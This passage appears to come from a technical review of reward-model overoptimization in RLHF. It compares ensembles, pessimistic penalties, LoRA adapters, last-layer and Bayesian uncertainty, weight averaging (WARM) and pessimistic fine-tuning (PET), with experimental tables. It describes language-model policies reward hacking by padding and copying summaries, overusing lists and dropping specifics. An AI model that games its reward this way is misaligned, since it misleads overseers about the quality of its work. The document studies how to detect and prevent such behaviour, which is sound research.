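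Ensembles allowed a weaker KL penalty, as in the Cambridge study, but the reduction was smaller. On TL;DR, the best β fell from 0.1 for a single reward model to 0.03 for the pretrain ensemble at base size, and from 0.03 to 0.01 at large size. Both are reductions of about a factor of three, measured on a coarse grid of β values. In the Cambridge study, the penalty needed to stop overoptimization completely fell by a factor of twenty.

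An ensemble of weak reward models could still fail badly. With base models on TL;DR, the evaluator's reward was about −0.96 under the strongest penalty, β = 0.5, whichever reward model supplied the score. At β = 0.01, a much weaker penalty, the reward was −1.78 for a single model, −1.31 for a finetune ensemble and −0.82 for a pretrain ensemble. The first two results were worse than those under the strongest penalty, where the policies had barely changed in training, and the third was only slightly better. The pretrain ensemble did best at β = 0.03, where the reward was −0.34.

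Pessimism had no consistent effect in PPO either. On Helpfulness with base models and β = 0.025, subtracting a standard deviation raised the finetune ensemble's result from 0.04 to 0.24 but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. On TL;DR with base models and β = 0.01, it also helped the finetune ensemble and hurt the pretrain ensemble, both slightly. The PPO results cover only the mean, the median and the mean minus one standard deviation, so they don't show whether a stronger penalty or the worst-case rule would have worked better. Coste and colleagues found both useful in PPO.

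On XSum/NLI, ensembles improved the frontier only slightly, and separate pretraining made almost no difference. Eisenstein and colleagues suspected that every reward model had led its policy to the same easy strategy of writing very short summaries.

A larger reward model is an obvious alternative to an ensemble. Five large models have about 3.9 billion parameters in total, compared with 3 billion for one XL model, so scoring a response takes roughly the same compute. In best-of-n, the pretrain ensemble of large models reached 85.0% on TL;DR and 79.2% on Helpfulness under the mean rule, while the single XL model reached 85.3% and 77.9%. In PPO, with each at its best β, the ensemble was well ahead on TL;DR (2.04 to 1.73) and about level on Helpfulness (2.29 to 2.32). Combining five pretrained models is therefore the slightly better option for a developer who already has them, but probably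 not for one who would have to pretrain them specially. Eisenstein and colleagues released all 15 of their pretrained models, so developers willing to use T5 can skip the pretraining.

### Five exploits that every ensemble missed

Better scores from automatic judges don't rule out reward hacking, so Eisenstein and colleagues read the optimized responses, looked for features that had changed dramatically, and tracked those features during training. They did this for policies trained on pretrain ensembles of large models under the mean rule, and for policies trained on each member alone.

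On Helpfulness, the policy trained against the ensemble learned to answer with lists. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After training, lists made up roughly half of this policy's answers, and roughly half of the answers from policies trained against three of the ensemble's five members.

On TL;DR, the ensemble's policy exploited the reward by doubling the length of its summaries and copying passages about twice as long from the original posts. Annotators had slightly preferred longer summaries and copying, and optimization increased both length and copying far beyond anything in the data.

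On XSum/NLI, summaries instead quickly became shorter and contained fewer numbers. Any date, sum of money or age in a summary can be wrong, so leaving these details out is an easy way to avoid errors.

These exploits have different causes. The TL;DR reward models exaggerated a real but weak tendency in the labels. In the Helpfulness data, lists weren't associated with preference, so the reward models must have learned to reward them indirectly, perhaps through some other feature that lists tend to have. On XSum/NLI, the reward models may have been right, since a vague sentence is often better supported by the article than a specific one. The reward didn't include informativeness, and an ensemble of factuality models can't correct that omission.

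The KL penalty had little chance of preventing the lists. If the reference policy wrote lists about as often as they occur in the preference data, raising their share from 8% to 50% needs only

$$0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.08} + 0.5\log\frac{0.5}{0.92} \approx 0.61 \text{ nats}$$

The policy that Eisenstein and colleagues examined had a β of 0.05, so this much drift lowered its average reward by about 0.03 points. A very small bonus for lists would have offset that loss.

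The evidence that pessimism would also have failed is less complete. The published curves cover only the mean rule, and on Helpfulness the policies of two of the five members did not use as many lists. Those two members may have scored lists lower, in which case the worst-case rule could have limited list use, or their policies may have exploited something else first. Scoring the same answers with and without list formatting, separately for each member, would have settled this. The evidence is stronger for the changes on XSum/NLI because all five members' policies made them.

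Later reward models have similar weaknesses. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people, GPT-4 and open reward models all favored certain formats. The models it examined strongly preferred responses with lists, bold text and exclamation marks. It also found that a policy could adopt these formats much more easily than improve its content.

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) measured how style affects the accuracy of open reward models with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. They used RM-Bench, a test that varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. When the better answer also had the more elaborate style, the three models picked it 87%, 88% and 93% of the time. When the worse answer had the more elaborate style, their accuracy fell to 46%, 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

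Length bias was less widely shared among the three reward models. On another benchmark, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 95% to 78% when the better answer was the shorter one, while the other two lost only about one percentage point. Their scores for padded answers might therefore differ enough for an ensemble to penalize padding, but none of the three could reliably discount elaborate formatting.

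### Why the members extrapolate alike

Reward models disagree most about close calls, where the comparisons barely determine which response is better. Eisenstein and colleagues cite earlier work on classifiers, which found that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the decision boundary but underestimate it far from the training data. Optimization moves the policy away from that boundary, toward responses that every member scores clearly above the reference policy's. If the members all learned the same trend, they extrapolate it in the same direction.

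A simple example shows how ensemble members can still agree at extreme values. Suppose the members add an average of 0.30 points for each standard deviation of extra length, and their rates have a standard deviation of 0.03. The comparisons include many responses one standard deviation longer than average, and the members' bonuses for these differ by about 0.03 points. No human has labeled a response ten standard deviations longer than average, for which the average bonus is 3.0 points and the members differ by about 0.3.

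Disagreement and the bonus have both grown tenfold. The mean minus one standard deviation still awards 2.7 points and keeps rising with length, so padding is still rewarded. Reversing the trend would require a weight above 10 on the standard deviation. A variance penalty eventually reverses it, because variance grows with the square of length, but with λ = 0.5 this happens only at 333 standard deviations of length. Pessimism works here only if disagreement grows quickly enough relative to the mistaken reward.

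Different pretraining seeds would help if they reversed the trend for some members. But all five T5 models had the same architecture, pretraining corpus and preference data, so any annotator habits in those data affected all of them. Eisenstein and colleagues call such shared mistakes "herding" in their title. Monteiro Paes and colleagues later proved that these mistakes remain however many members an ensemble has.

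Eisenstein and colleagues expected the same problem with other uncertainty estimates that ignore distance from the training data. One is Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and measures how much its outputs vary. They recommended methods that explicitly represent how far a response is from the preference data.

### Why the Cambridge results looked better

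Coste and colleagues wrote that pessimistic ensembles "practically eliminate" overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and that combining them with a small KL penalty prevents it in PPO. Eisenstein and colleagues ran a similar experiment and reached more negative conclusions. Weaker ensembles can't explain the difference, because Eisenstein's reward models were mostly at least as large as Coste's and included pretrain ensembles as well as finetune ensembles.

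Human labels probably explain some of the exploits that survived, because annotators can share habits that the Cambridge study's random label flips didn't simulate. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier summarization project that collected 60,000 comparisons and ended with a model that mostly copied the opening sentences of its source. The researchers on that project thought labelers under time pressure had treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The members of an ensemble trained on such labels would all learn to reward copying.

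The policies also had more opportunity to find exploits. Eisenstein and colleagues trained for 20,000 steps at each value of β and evaluated the last checkpoint, while most of the Cambridge PPO results come from 3,000 steps, with one longer run of 10,000. The step counts aren't directly comparable because batch sizes and learning rates differed. But training to convergence shows a penalty's eventual effect, which a shorter run can miss if it ends before the damage appears.

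The choice of evaluator also mattered because T5-XXL, like the Cambridge gold model, couldn't reveal errors it shared with the proxies. Among the policies trained with large pretrain ensembles on TL;DR, the one trained with the mean rule at β = 0.01 received the highest average reward from T5-XXL, 2.04. In that setting, summaries doubled in length and copied more from their sources. The longer summaries may have been better, but scores from an evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the proxies can't show that.

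PaLM 2 had not been fine-tuned on those comparisons, and its ratings revealed more reward hacking. For some PPO policies, win rates judged by PaLM 2 fell as drift increased, while T5-XXL's ratings showed a smaller problem or none. Even PaLM 2 may have missed some exploits, since *From Lists to Emojis* found format biases in GPT-4, another general-purpose model that researchers use as a judge. Eisenstein and colleagues didn't ask people to compare the final responses, so it is unknown how much their judges' ratings still differ from those of human readers.

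## Uncertainty estimates that cost less than a full ensemble

Five reward models take about five times as much memory as one, and five times as much compute to score a response. A 7-billion-parameter reward model fills about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so an ensemble of five fills 70. PPO also needs memory for the policy, the reference policy and usually a value model that predicts rewards. A developer with that much memory could instead run one much larger reward model, which would also be harder to exploit.

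Several methods estimate uncertainty from a single network, sometimes with small additions. Most of them keep the KL penalty, so their value depends on how much they improve on that penalty alone.

### Small adapters instead of whole models

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network without changing its original weights. For a weight matrix of size *d* × *d*, it learns a correction *BA*, where *B* has *r* columns and *A* has *r* rows. With *d* = 4,096 and *r* = 32, the correction has about 262,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five reward models can then share one copy of the original network and differ only in their corrections, called adapters. Zhai and colleagues trained an ensemble of five this way on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, adjusting a number of parameters equal to 1.25% of the model's total.

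Adapters on the same network tend to end up alike, so Zhai and colleagues added a diversity term to the training loss. They stack the five *A* matrices into one matrix. Its rank, the number of independent rows, is at most *r* if the five are identical and can reach 5*r* if they all differ. Rank is hard to optimize directly, so they maximize a smooth substitute, the sum of the stack's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. When the nonzero singular values are equal, this ratio is the square root of the rank, so it is about 2.2 times as large for five fully distinct adapters as for five copies of one.

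Different weights don't guarantee that the members disagree where the reward is wrong. The loss, as written, also fits only the average of the five scores to the comparisons. Raising one member's score by a point and lowering another's by a point leaves the loss unchanged, so the members need not agree even on familiar responses. In practice, the disagreement behaved fairly well on summarization, rising gradually as the policy drifted. Without the diversity term, disagreement rose quickly over the first 50 nats, which made it hard to tell good summaries from the overoptimized ones that appeared between about 50 and 100 nats.

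Zhai and colleagues then compared their method, UP-RLHF, with a KL penalty alone. The summarization policy had 1.3 billion parameters, the reward models 350 million and the gold model 6 billion. Over four seeds, UP-RLHF reached a higher gold reward with less drift. The KL-only policy used a single, fully fine-tuned reward model, so this comparison doesn't separate the benefit of averaging from that of the penalty. A second test does. The policy still overoptimized significantly when trained on the mean reward from the same adapters, and adding the uncertainty penalty eliminated the overoptimization. This is stronger support for pessimism than Eisenstein and colleagues found, although here the gold model had supplied the training labels.

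UP-RLHF also performed best on Anthropic's human-labeled helpfulness data. The gold model used to check the reward model there was the smaller of the two, with 3 billion parameters to the reward model's 7 billion.

### Several heads on one network

Ahmed and colleagues had the ensemble members share one network except for the final linear layer, or head. If *e* is the vector of features the network computes for a response, head *i*, with weights w_i, scores the response as w_i · e, and the lowest of three scores becomes the reward. On AlpacaFarm instructions, three heads reached about the same gold reward as three separate models, and both did better than ordinary PPO. The separate models trained for three epochs each and the shared network for one, so the shared network needed about a ninth as many passes over the data.

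Three heads can disagree along at most two independent directions in feature space. The variance of their scores is eᵀCe, where *e* is the feature vector and *C* is the covariance matrix of the heads' weights, which has rank at most two. The 1.3-billion-parameter OPT network has 2,048 features, so in at least 2,046 independent directions, a change in the features moves all three scores by the same amount. An exploit that lies in those directions doesn't change the heads' disagreement. The three separate models may have done no better because they also came from one pretrained model and weren't very diverse.

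*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reports that, in earlier work, LoRA ensembles roughly matched full ensembles in best-of-n sampling, while ensembles of final layers brought only limited improvement.

### How well the comparisons cover a response

A developer can also estimate the uncertainty in the final layer without training extra heads. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, define it as

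$$U(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1}\, e(x,y)}, \qquad M_D = \alpha I + \sum_{i} e_i e_i^\top$$

The sum runs over every response in the comparison data, preferred or not. The term αI keeps the matrix invertible, and *b* sets how conservative the estimate is.

Suppose there are only two features, and α is negligible. The first feature has the value 1 in 10,000 training responses and the second has the value 1 in four others, so M_D has 10,000 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With *b* = 1, a new response with only the first feature gets an uncertainty of √(1/10,000) = 0.01, and one with only the second gets √(1/4) = 0.5. This is Jin and colleagues' 1/√N rule for rarely tried actions, applied to features.

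Zhang and colleagues prove that *U* plus a constant bounds the gap between the learned and true rewards with high probability if the network is infinitely wide and meets a further technical condition. For real networks the right *b* is unknown, so they chose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15. The estimate takes very little computation. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096 features, so the matrix has 16.8 million entries, and a developer needs to invert it only once.

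During PPO with a 7-billion-parameter proxy reward model and a 13-billion-parameter gold model, *U* generally rose as the gap between proxy and gold rewards grew. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter reward models, slightly larger in total than the single proxy, gave a worse signal. On TL;DR, the ensemble's disagreement didn't rise steadily with the gap, and using five models didn't help. For a fixed amount of memory, one larger model with a last-layer estimate therefore looks better than several small models.

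The formula can underestimate uncertainty because preference labels carry information only about differences between responses, while M_D sums each response's features separately. If both responses in every comparison are polite, the formula counts politeness as well covered, even though no annotator chose between a polite answer and a rude one. The formula also doesn't penalize annotators' biases. Long answers are common in most comparison data, so *U* is small for them whether or not the reward model overrates length.

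### One penalty for the whole policy

The usual way to apply *U* is to subtract it from the reward of each response. Zhang and colleagues' method, AdvPO, penalizes the policy's average feature vector instead. Because the reward is linear in the features, a policy's average reward is gᵀw, where *g* is the average of *e* over the policy's responses and *w* holds the head's weights. An imaginary adversary picks the worst weights within the confidence region around the learned weights ŵ. The two approaches then give

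$$\text{whole policy: } g^\top \hat w - b\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1} g} \qquad\quad \text{each response: } g^\top \hat w - b\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sqrt{e^\top M_D^{-1} e}\Big]$$

The length of an average vector can't exceed the average length of the vectors, so the whole-policy penalty is never the larger of the two.

In the two-feature example, suppose the first feature is zero for all of a policy's responses, and the second is 1 for half of them and −1 for the other half. The per-response penalty is 0.5 for every response. The average vector is zero, so the whole-policy penalty is zero. If the learned weight on the second feature is too high, the reward model overrates half the responses and underrates the other half by the same amount, so the average reward is still correct. The per-response penalty protects against both halves being overrated at once, which no single set of weights could cause.

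AdvPO also subtracts the average features of some reference responses from *g*, such as the responses annotators preferred. The penalty then depends only on how the policy's answers differ from acceptable ones. During training, each response receives the reward

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) - b\,\frac{e(x,y)^\top M_D^{-1} g}{\sqrt{g^\top M_D^{-1} g}}$$

This lowers the reward for responses that would move the policy further in a poorly covered direction and raises it for responses that would move the policy back.

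Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO using reward models trained on human labels. They used the same KL coefficient, β = 0.05, for AdvPO and ordinary PPO. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers in both orders, and three people voted whenever its verdicts conflicted or it called a tie. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the first method in each row.

| Comparison | Anthropic dialogues | TL;DR |
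|---|---|---|
| AdvPO vs. PPO | 31 / 49 / 20 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO vs. PPO with reference responses | 35.5 / 39.5 / 25 | 55 / 6 / 39 |
| Per-response penalty vs. PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs. per-response penalty | 36 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| AdvPO vs. LoRA ensemble | 65.5 / 15.5 / 19 | 84 / 0 / 16 |

The second row is the fairest test of the uncertainty penalty because both policies had the reference responses. Much of AdvPO's lead on TL;DR disappears in that row. With 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts, neither margin is significant at the 5% level in a sign test that ignores ties, although the two combined are.

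The choice of checkpoint may also have favored AdvPO. For PPO, Zhang and colleagues kept the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward on validation prompts, which could easily be overoptimized. For AdvPO, they also required that uncertainty had not kept rising. They used only one value of the KL coefficient β, so a better-tuned KL penalty might have closed some of the gap between PPO and AdvPO.

AdvPO beat the LoRA ensemble by more than it beat ordinary PPO, which suggests that the LoRA ensemble did worse than a KL penalty alone. That conflicts with Zhai and colleagues' result. Zhang and colleagues tried two versions of the ensemble and reported the better one, but they had less reason to tune a competing method than their own.

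### A Bayesian estimate from one model

Many settings of a reward model's weights would fit the comparisons nearly as well as the trained ones, and they would score unfamiliar responses differently. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* estimates how differently. It first trains one reward model with a LoRA adapter in the usual way. It then approximates the plausible adapter weights by a normal distribution centered on the trained ones, a method called the Laplace approximation. The covariance Σ is the inverse of the curvature of the training objective, which includes a term that keeps the weights small. Where the loss curves sharply, even a small change in the weights would fit the data much worse, so the plausible range is narrow. The variance of a response's score is then

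$$\Lambda(x,y) = \nabla r(x,y)^\top\, \Sigma\, \nabla r(x,y)$$

where ∇r is the gradient of the score with respect to the adapter's weights.

This has the same form as AdvPO's estimate, with the gradient in place of the last-layer features, so it reflects uncertainty throughout the adapted network. The curvature also comes from the comparison loss, which depends only on differences between scores. If the two responses in every comparison were equally polite, the effect of politeness on the score would stay uncertain. But each estimate needs a backward pass to compute the gradient.

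The estimate also avoids the sampling noise of a variance computed from five scores, because Λ comes from a formula. But the formula assumes the score changes linearly with the weights, which holds only near the trained weights.

The experiment repeated the Cambridge study's best-of-*n* test with a 70-million-parameter reward model and *n* up to 12,500. Without a penalty, the single model's gold reward eventually fell as *n* increased. Subtracting a multiple of either the variance or the standard deviation helped considerably, and about equally. An ordinary ensemble also beat the unpenalized single model, and adding the Laplace penalty to the ensemble improved it further. Best-of-*n* uses no KL penalty, so these results don't show how much the uncertainty estimate would help when combined with one.

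The ensemble version treats its members' errors as independent, so the penalty is too small for errors they share.

### Reward models that output a distribution

A reward model can also output a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, learn both from ordinary comparisons. The difference between two responses' scores then has mean μ₁ − μ₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂², and the predicted chance that annotators prefer the first response is the average of the sigmoid over that distribution:

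$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal N(\mu_1-\mu_2,\;\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)}\big[\sigma(z)\big]$$

Here σ(z) is the sigmoid function. If the mean gap is 2, the prediction is 88% with no spread and about 77% when the gap has a standard deviation of 2. Spread therefore increases the loss when the label agrees with the model's prediction. When the label disagrees, spread reduces the loss by raising the probability given to that label from 12% to 23%, so training widens the distribution for responses whose labels the model often gets wrong.

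However, a single comparison can't determine both the mean gap and the spread, because a mean gap of about 1.2 with no spread also predicts 77%. The model can separate the two only by fitting many comparisons at once.

Sun and colleagues found that penalizing σ worked less well than penalizing a measure of overlap. They compute the Bhattacharyya coefficient between a response's score distribution and those of other recent responses, and average it:

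$$\mathrm{BC} = \frac{\sqrt{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}}{s}\; e^{-\Delta^2/(4s^2)}$$

Here Δ is the gap between the two means, and s² is the sum of the two variances. The coefficient is 1 for identical distributions and approaches 0 as they separate. This is an odd measure of uncertainty for catching exploits, because a response whose mean is far from the others gets a smaller penalty. Suppose all the other responses have the same mean and every σ is 1. A response with that mean has an overlap of 1, but if the reward model overrates it by 4 points, the overlap drops to 0.14. With Sun and colleagues' λ of 10, the penalty falls from 10 points to 1.4, so the overrated response gets both a higher reward and a smaller penalty. If the policy then produces such responses often, their overlap with one another increases and the penalty rises again, which might limit the damage.

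It still did well in training. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with 8-billion-parameter reward models and used GPT-4o-mini to compare the policy's answers with GPT-4o's. The table shows each run's highest win rate and when it occurred.

| Reward | Highest win rate | Training step |
|---|---|---|
| Single standard model | 49.1% | 640 |
| Ensemble of five, mean | 47.0% | 896 |
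| Ensemble of five, worst-case | 50.3% | 896 |
| Ensemble of five, variance-penalized | 47.8% | 896 |
| Distribution with overlap penalty | 54.7% | 960 |

The table compares peaks, so stopping the standard run earlier could not have closed the gap. By this measure, the ensembles delayed overoptimization without producing much better policies. The comparison wasn't quite even, because Sun and colleagues tried several values of λ for their own method but took the ensemble's λ of 0.5 from the Cambridge study.

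People's opinions of a response may not be symmetric like a normal distribution. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) estimates quantiles of the reward instead. To learn the 10th percentile, for example, the loss is 0.9 for each point the estimate is too high and 0.1 for each point it is too low. This loss is smallest when 10% of the observed values lie below the estimate. A policy trained with the lower quantiles can then avoid responses that might turn out badly.

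### Which uncertainty to penalize

A wide distribution can mean that people disagree about a response (aleatoric uncertainty) or that the model has too little data to judge it (epistemic uncertainty). More data reduces only epistemic uncertainty. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) assigns variance outputs to the aleatoric kind and Bayesian reward models to the epistemic kind.

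Suppose 10,000 annotators rate a response and half of them like it. They disagree as much as possible, but their ratings are enough to estimate the approval rate to within about one percentage point. If only four annotators rate another response and all of them like it, they agree completely, but the true approval rate could plausibly be 60%. A policy will tend to exploit responses like the second, which resemble the rarely tried actions in Jin and colleagues' example, so a penalty against overoptimization should target lack of data rather than annotator disagreement.

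Penalizing disagreement among people steers the policy away from answers that some people love and others hate, but it doesn't correct an overestimate of the average rating. A developer may want this penalty for safety or fairness, though it also discourages useful answers to divisive questions.

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, argues for discounting the reward for both uncertainties, reasoning that a reward is more likely to misstate the real goal where annotators disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6%, but the tests used grid worlds and simulated robot control with synthetic annotators. The method also assumes that the reward's average error is limited by a function that rises with both uncertainties. A bias shared by all annotators would break that assumption.

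Separating disagreement among people from lack of data requires an ensemble of models that each output a distribution, which takes much of the compute that avoiding an ensemble would save. The average of the models' variances estimates the disagreement, and the variance of their means estimates the lack of data. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes earlier work that combined ensembles with such outputs and improved both reward accuracy and the resulting policies.

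Sun and colleagues' overlap measure responded to both kinds of uncertainty in separate tests. It rose as they flipped more training labels, up to half, then fell as most labels came to agree on the reversed preference. It was also higher on mathematics, law, Chinese and Japanese than on ordinary chat, while a five-model ensemble's disagreement hardly varied. But they measured overlap among the responses within each dataset, so mathematics answers that deserve similar scores would overlap heavily even if the model scored them perfectly.

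### Averaging weights and giving up the disagreement

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, dropped the uncertainty estimate. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained model, averaged their weights parameter by parameter, and used the single averaged network as the reward model. Averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally ruin their accuracy, but models that share pretraining stay close enough that averaging their weights also gives an accurate network. To make the models more varied, Ramé and colleagues changed the data order, learning rate and dropout, and started the runs from different checkpoints of the same supervised fine-tuning.

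Averaging weights suppresses rare features more than averaging scores does. In Ramé and colleagues' simplified model, each fine-tuning run learns a given feature with probability *p*. Averaging scores gives the feature a weight proportional to *p*, while averaging weights gives it *p*², because the feature must be in both the network's internal representation and its final layer. A feature that 90% of runs learn keeps a weight of 0.81, but one that 20% learn keeps only 0.04. This reduces the influence of random label errors, which different runs memorize in different ways. A feature that every run learns keeps its full weight, so errors shared by all runs become relatively more important. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every member relies on summary length, the averaged model probably will too.

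"WARM: On the Benefits of Weight Averaged Reward Models" tests WARM on TL;DR summarization with a KL penalty in every run. A policy trained with six averaged models beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time. WARM also had a better reward-KL frontier, measured by a larger control reward model, and its best KL coefficient (β) was lower than the single model's. Averaging ten models delayed overoptimization further but didn't raise the peak reward.

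This is a large gain over a KL penalty with a single reward model. However, the same large PaLM model labeled the training comparisons and judged the final policies, so any bias it passed on to the reward models would count as an improvement. Averaging the weights of two models worked better than averaging their scores, as an ordinary ensemble does, but Ramé and colleagues didn't test larger score ensembles because of the resources required. WARM also can't combine models with different pretraining, which made the best ensembles in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

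### Memory and scoring costs

The table estimates what each method would need for a 7-billion-parameter reward model with 4,096 features, stored at two bytes per parameter.

| Method | Memory during PPO | Passes to score a response | Reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five full models | 70 GB | 5 | Five runs |
| Five LoRA adapters | About 14.2 GB | 5 | One joint run |
| Several heads | 14 GB | 1 | One run |
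| Last-layer estimate | About 14 GB | 1 | One run |
| Laplace approximation | 14 GB plus adapter and covariance | 1 forward, 1 backward | One run, then a curvature estimate |
| Mean and spread | 14 GB | 1 | One run |
| Six models averaged by weight | 14 GB | 1 | Six runs |

The training column overstates the cost of weight averaging for a developer who has already trained several reward models while searching for good settings.

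LoRA adapters solve the memory problem, but the ensemble must still score every response five times, which Zhang and colleagues warn can become a serious bottleneck. The slowdown depends on the rest of the training run. A policy writes its answer one token at a time, while a reward model can read the finished answer in a single pass, so scoring five times may increase the run's total time by much less than a factor of five. Memory is the stricter limit, because a reward model that doesn't fit can't run without more hardware.

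## Optimizing a pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

In the Cambridge study, even the pessimistic ensembles needed a small KL penalty to stop overoptimization in PPO. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* that a developer can drop the penalty if the reward model itself is pessimistic enough. Their method, PET (pessimistic reward fine-tuning), searches for responses that a single reward model scores highly, and trains that model to lower those scores unless the comparisons support them. This requires no uncertainty estimates. PPO then optimizes against the finished reward model as usual, without running an ensemble or keeping a reference policy in memory.

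### Lowering the scores that the data doesn't support

Many reward models fit a set of comparisons about equally well. PET looks for the one that gives the lowest score to the policy a developer would get by optimizing it. Best-of-n sampling stands in for that optimized policy, so the objective is

$$\min_r\; \Big\{ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{best}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big] + \gamma\, L(r) \Big\}$$

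Here y_best is the response that *r* scores highest among *n* draws from a base policy, y_ref is a response from the reference policy, and L(r) is the average Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons. A larger γ keeps the result closer to an ordinary reward model. Without the reference response, training could reduce the total indefinitely by lowering every score equally, which doesn't change the Bradley-Terry loss.

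In the original problem, the policy is optimized to raise its score while the reward model is optimized to lower it. This is often unstable because the policy has to keep adapting to a changing reward. Best-of-n avoids the instability because choosing the response that *r* scores highest is already the best way to choose among *n* responses under *r*, which leaves only the minimization over *r*.

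Training begins with an ordinary reward model. For each prompt in a batch of comparisons, the algorithm draws 64 responses from the base policy and keeps the one that the current reward model scores highest. It also draws one response from the reference policy. The update lowers the score of the kept response, raises the score of the reference response, and trains the model to predict the human choices in the batch. The next batch uses the updated model to select responses. Xu and colleagues report that after one pass through the data, the reward model's loss on the comparisons was about as low as before.

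A simplified case shows which rewards survive. Suppose the best-of-64 responses always have some feature, the reference responses never do, and annotators choose the response with the feature a share *p* of the time. Ordinary training gives the feature a bonus of log[p/(1−p)]. If a share *f* of the comparisons pit a response with the feature against one without it, PET lowers the bonus until

$$\sigma(\text{bonus}) = p - \frac{1}{\gamma f}$$

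or until it reaches zero, when best-of-n stops selecting for the feature. Xu and colleagues used γ = 10, which gives these values:

| Annotators choose the feature | Comparisons that test it | Ordinary bonus | Bonus after PET |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | All | 2.20 | 1.39 |
| 90% | One in five | 2.20 | 0 |
| 70% | All | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| 60% | All | 0.41 | 0 |

PET can therefore remove a bonus that every member of an ensemble would have agreed on, whether or not the underlying preference is correct, as long as few comparisons support it or the preference is weak. It should erase signals like the TL;DR annotators' slight preference for longer summaries, and the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward in RLHF*, reports that PET removed most of the reward model's bias toward long responses. If annotators strongly favored a feature out of habit, much of its bonus would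 remain.

### Results on summaries and film reviews

Xu and colleagues used 1-billion-parameter Pythia models for both the policy and the reward model. On TL;DR, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model compared each summary with the one a person had written. The supervised policy, before any optimization, won 25.6% of these comparisons. Best-of-n improved on that with either reward model:

| Best-of-n win rate | n = 16 | n = 32 | n = 64 | n = 128 |
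|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 28.4% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 34.2% |
| PET reward model | 38.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% | 36.8% |

At *n* = 64, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%. Its lead over the ordinary model shrank from 10 points at *n* = 16 to less than 3 at *n* = 128. PET seems to have made the reward model better at ranking fairly ordinary summaries. Its lead can't come from preventing a decline, because the ordinary model's win rate was still rising up to *n* = 128, or about 3.9 nats.

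The PPO runs test the claim about the KL penalty directly.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | β = 0.05 | 40.2% | 9.2 nats |
| Ordinary | None | 7.2% | 192.6 nats |
| PET | β = 0.05 | 36.0% | 11.6 nats |
| PET | None | 40.8% | 114.0 nats |

Without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the ordinary reward model collapsed, but the one trained on the PET reward model did not. This is the best evidence for PET. The optimizer, data and model size were the same in both runs.

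The case against the KL penalty is weaker. An ordinary reward model with a standard KL penalty came within 0.6 points of PET's win rate while the policy drifted less than a tenth as far. Combining PET with the KL penalty produced slightly more drift than the ordinary model with the penalty, and a win rate 4 points lower. Xu and colleagues interpret this as the KL penalty excluding good policies far from the reference. But it also means that training with the ordinary reward model worked better at a drift of around 10 nats, which is hard to reconcile with PET's advantage in best-of-n. They tried only one value of the KL coefficient β, so a different value might have changed either result.

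They also compared PET with methods that train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO), which rearranges the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Any policy therefore implies a reward model, and log Z(x) cancels in the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. DPO adjusts the policy until its implied rewards predict the annotators' choices. RPO adds an imitation loss to DPO, and chi-squared preference optimization (χPO) penalizes large probability ratios more heavily than KL does.

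The second task in the table was to write positive continuations of IMDB film reviews. A sentiment model supplied both the preference labels and the final scores, so the gold reward was known exactly.

| Method | TL;DR, wins against people | TL;DR, PET's wins against it | IMDB, positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised policy | 25.6% | 72.0% | 89.6% |
| Best-of-64, ordinary reward | 32.0% | 61.6% | 90.7% |
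| PPO with KL penalty | 40.2% | 57.2% | 91.8% |
| DPO | 38.8% | 50.1% | 95.0% |
| RPO | 34.0% | 58.4% | 93.5% |
| χPO | 39.2% | 52.8% | 92.8% |
| PET and PPO, no KL penalty | 40.8% | | 98.3% |

PET beat PPO with a KL penalty more clearly head to head than their win rates against human responses suggest, but it only tied with DPO. The IMDB result is less decisive when the appendix is included, where Xu and colleagues repeat the experiment with another seed. PET averaged 96.1% over both seeds, so the second run scored about 93.9%, below DPO's 95.0%. On TL;DR, the second seed slightly widened PET's lead over PPO with a KL penalty.

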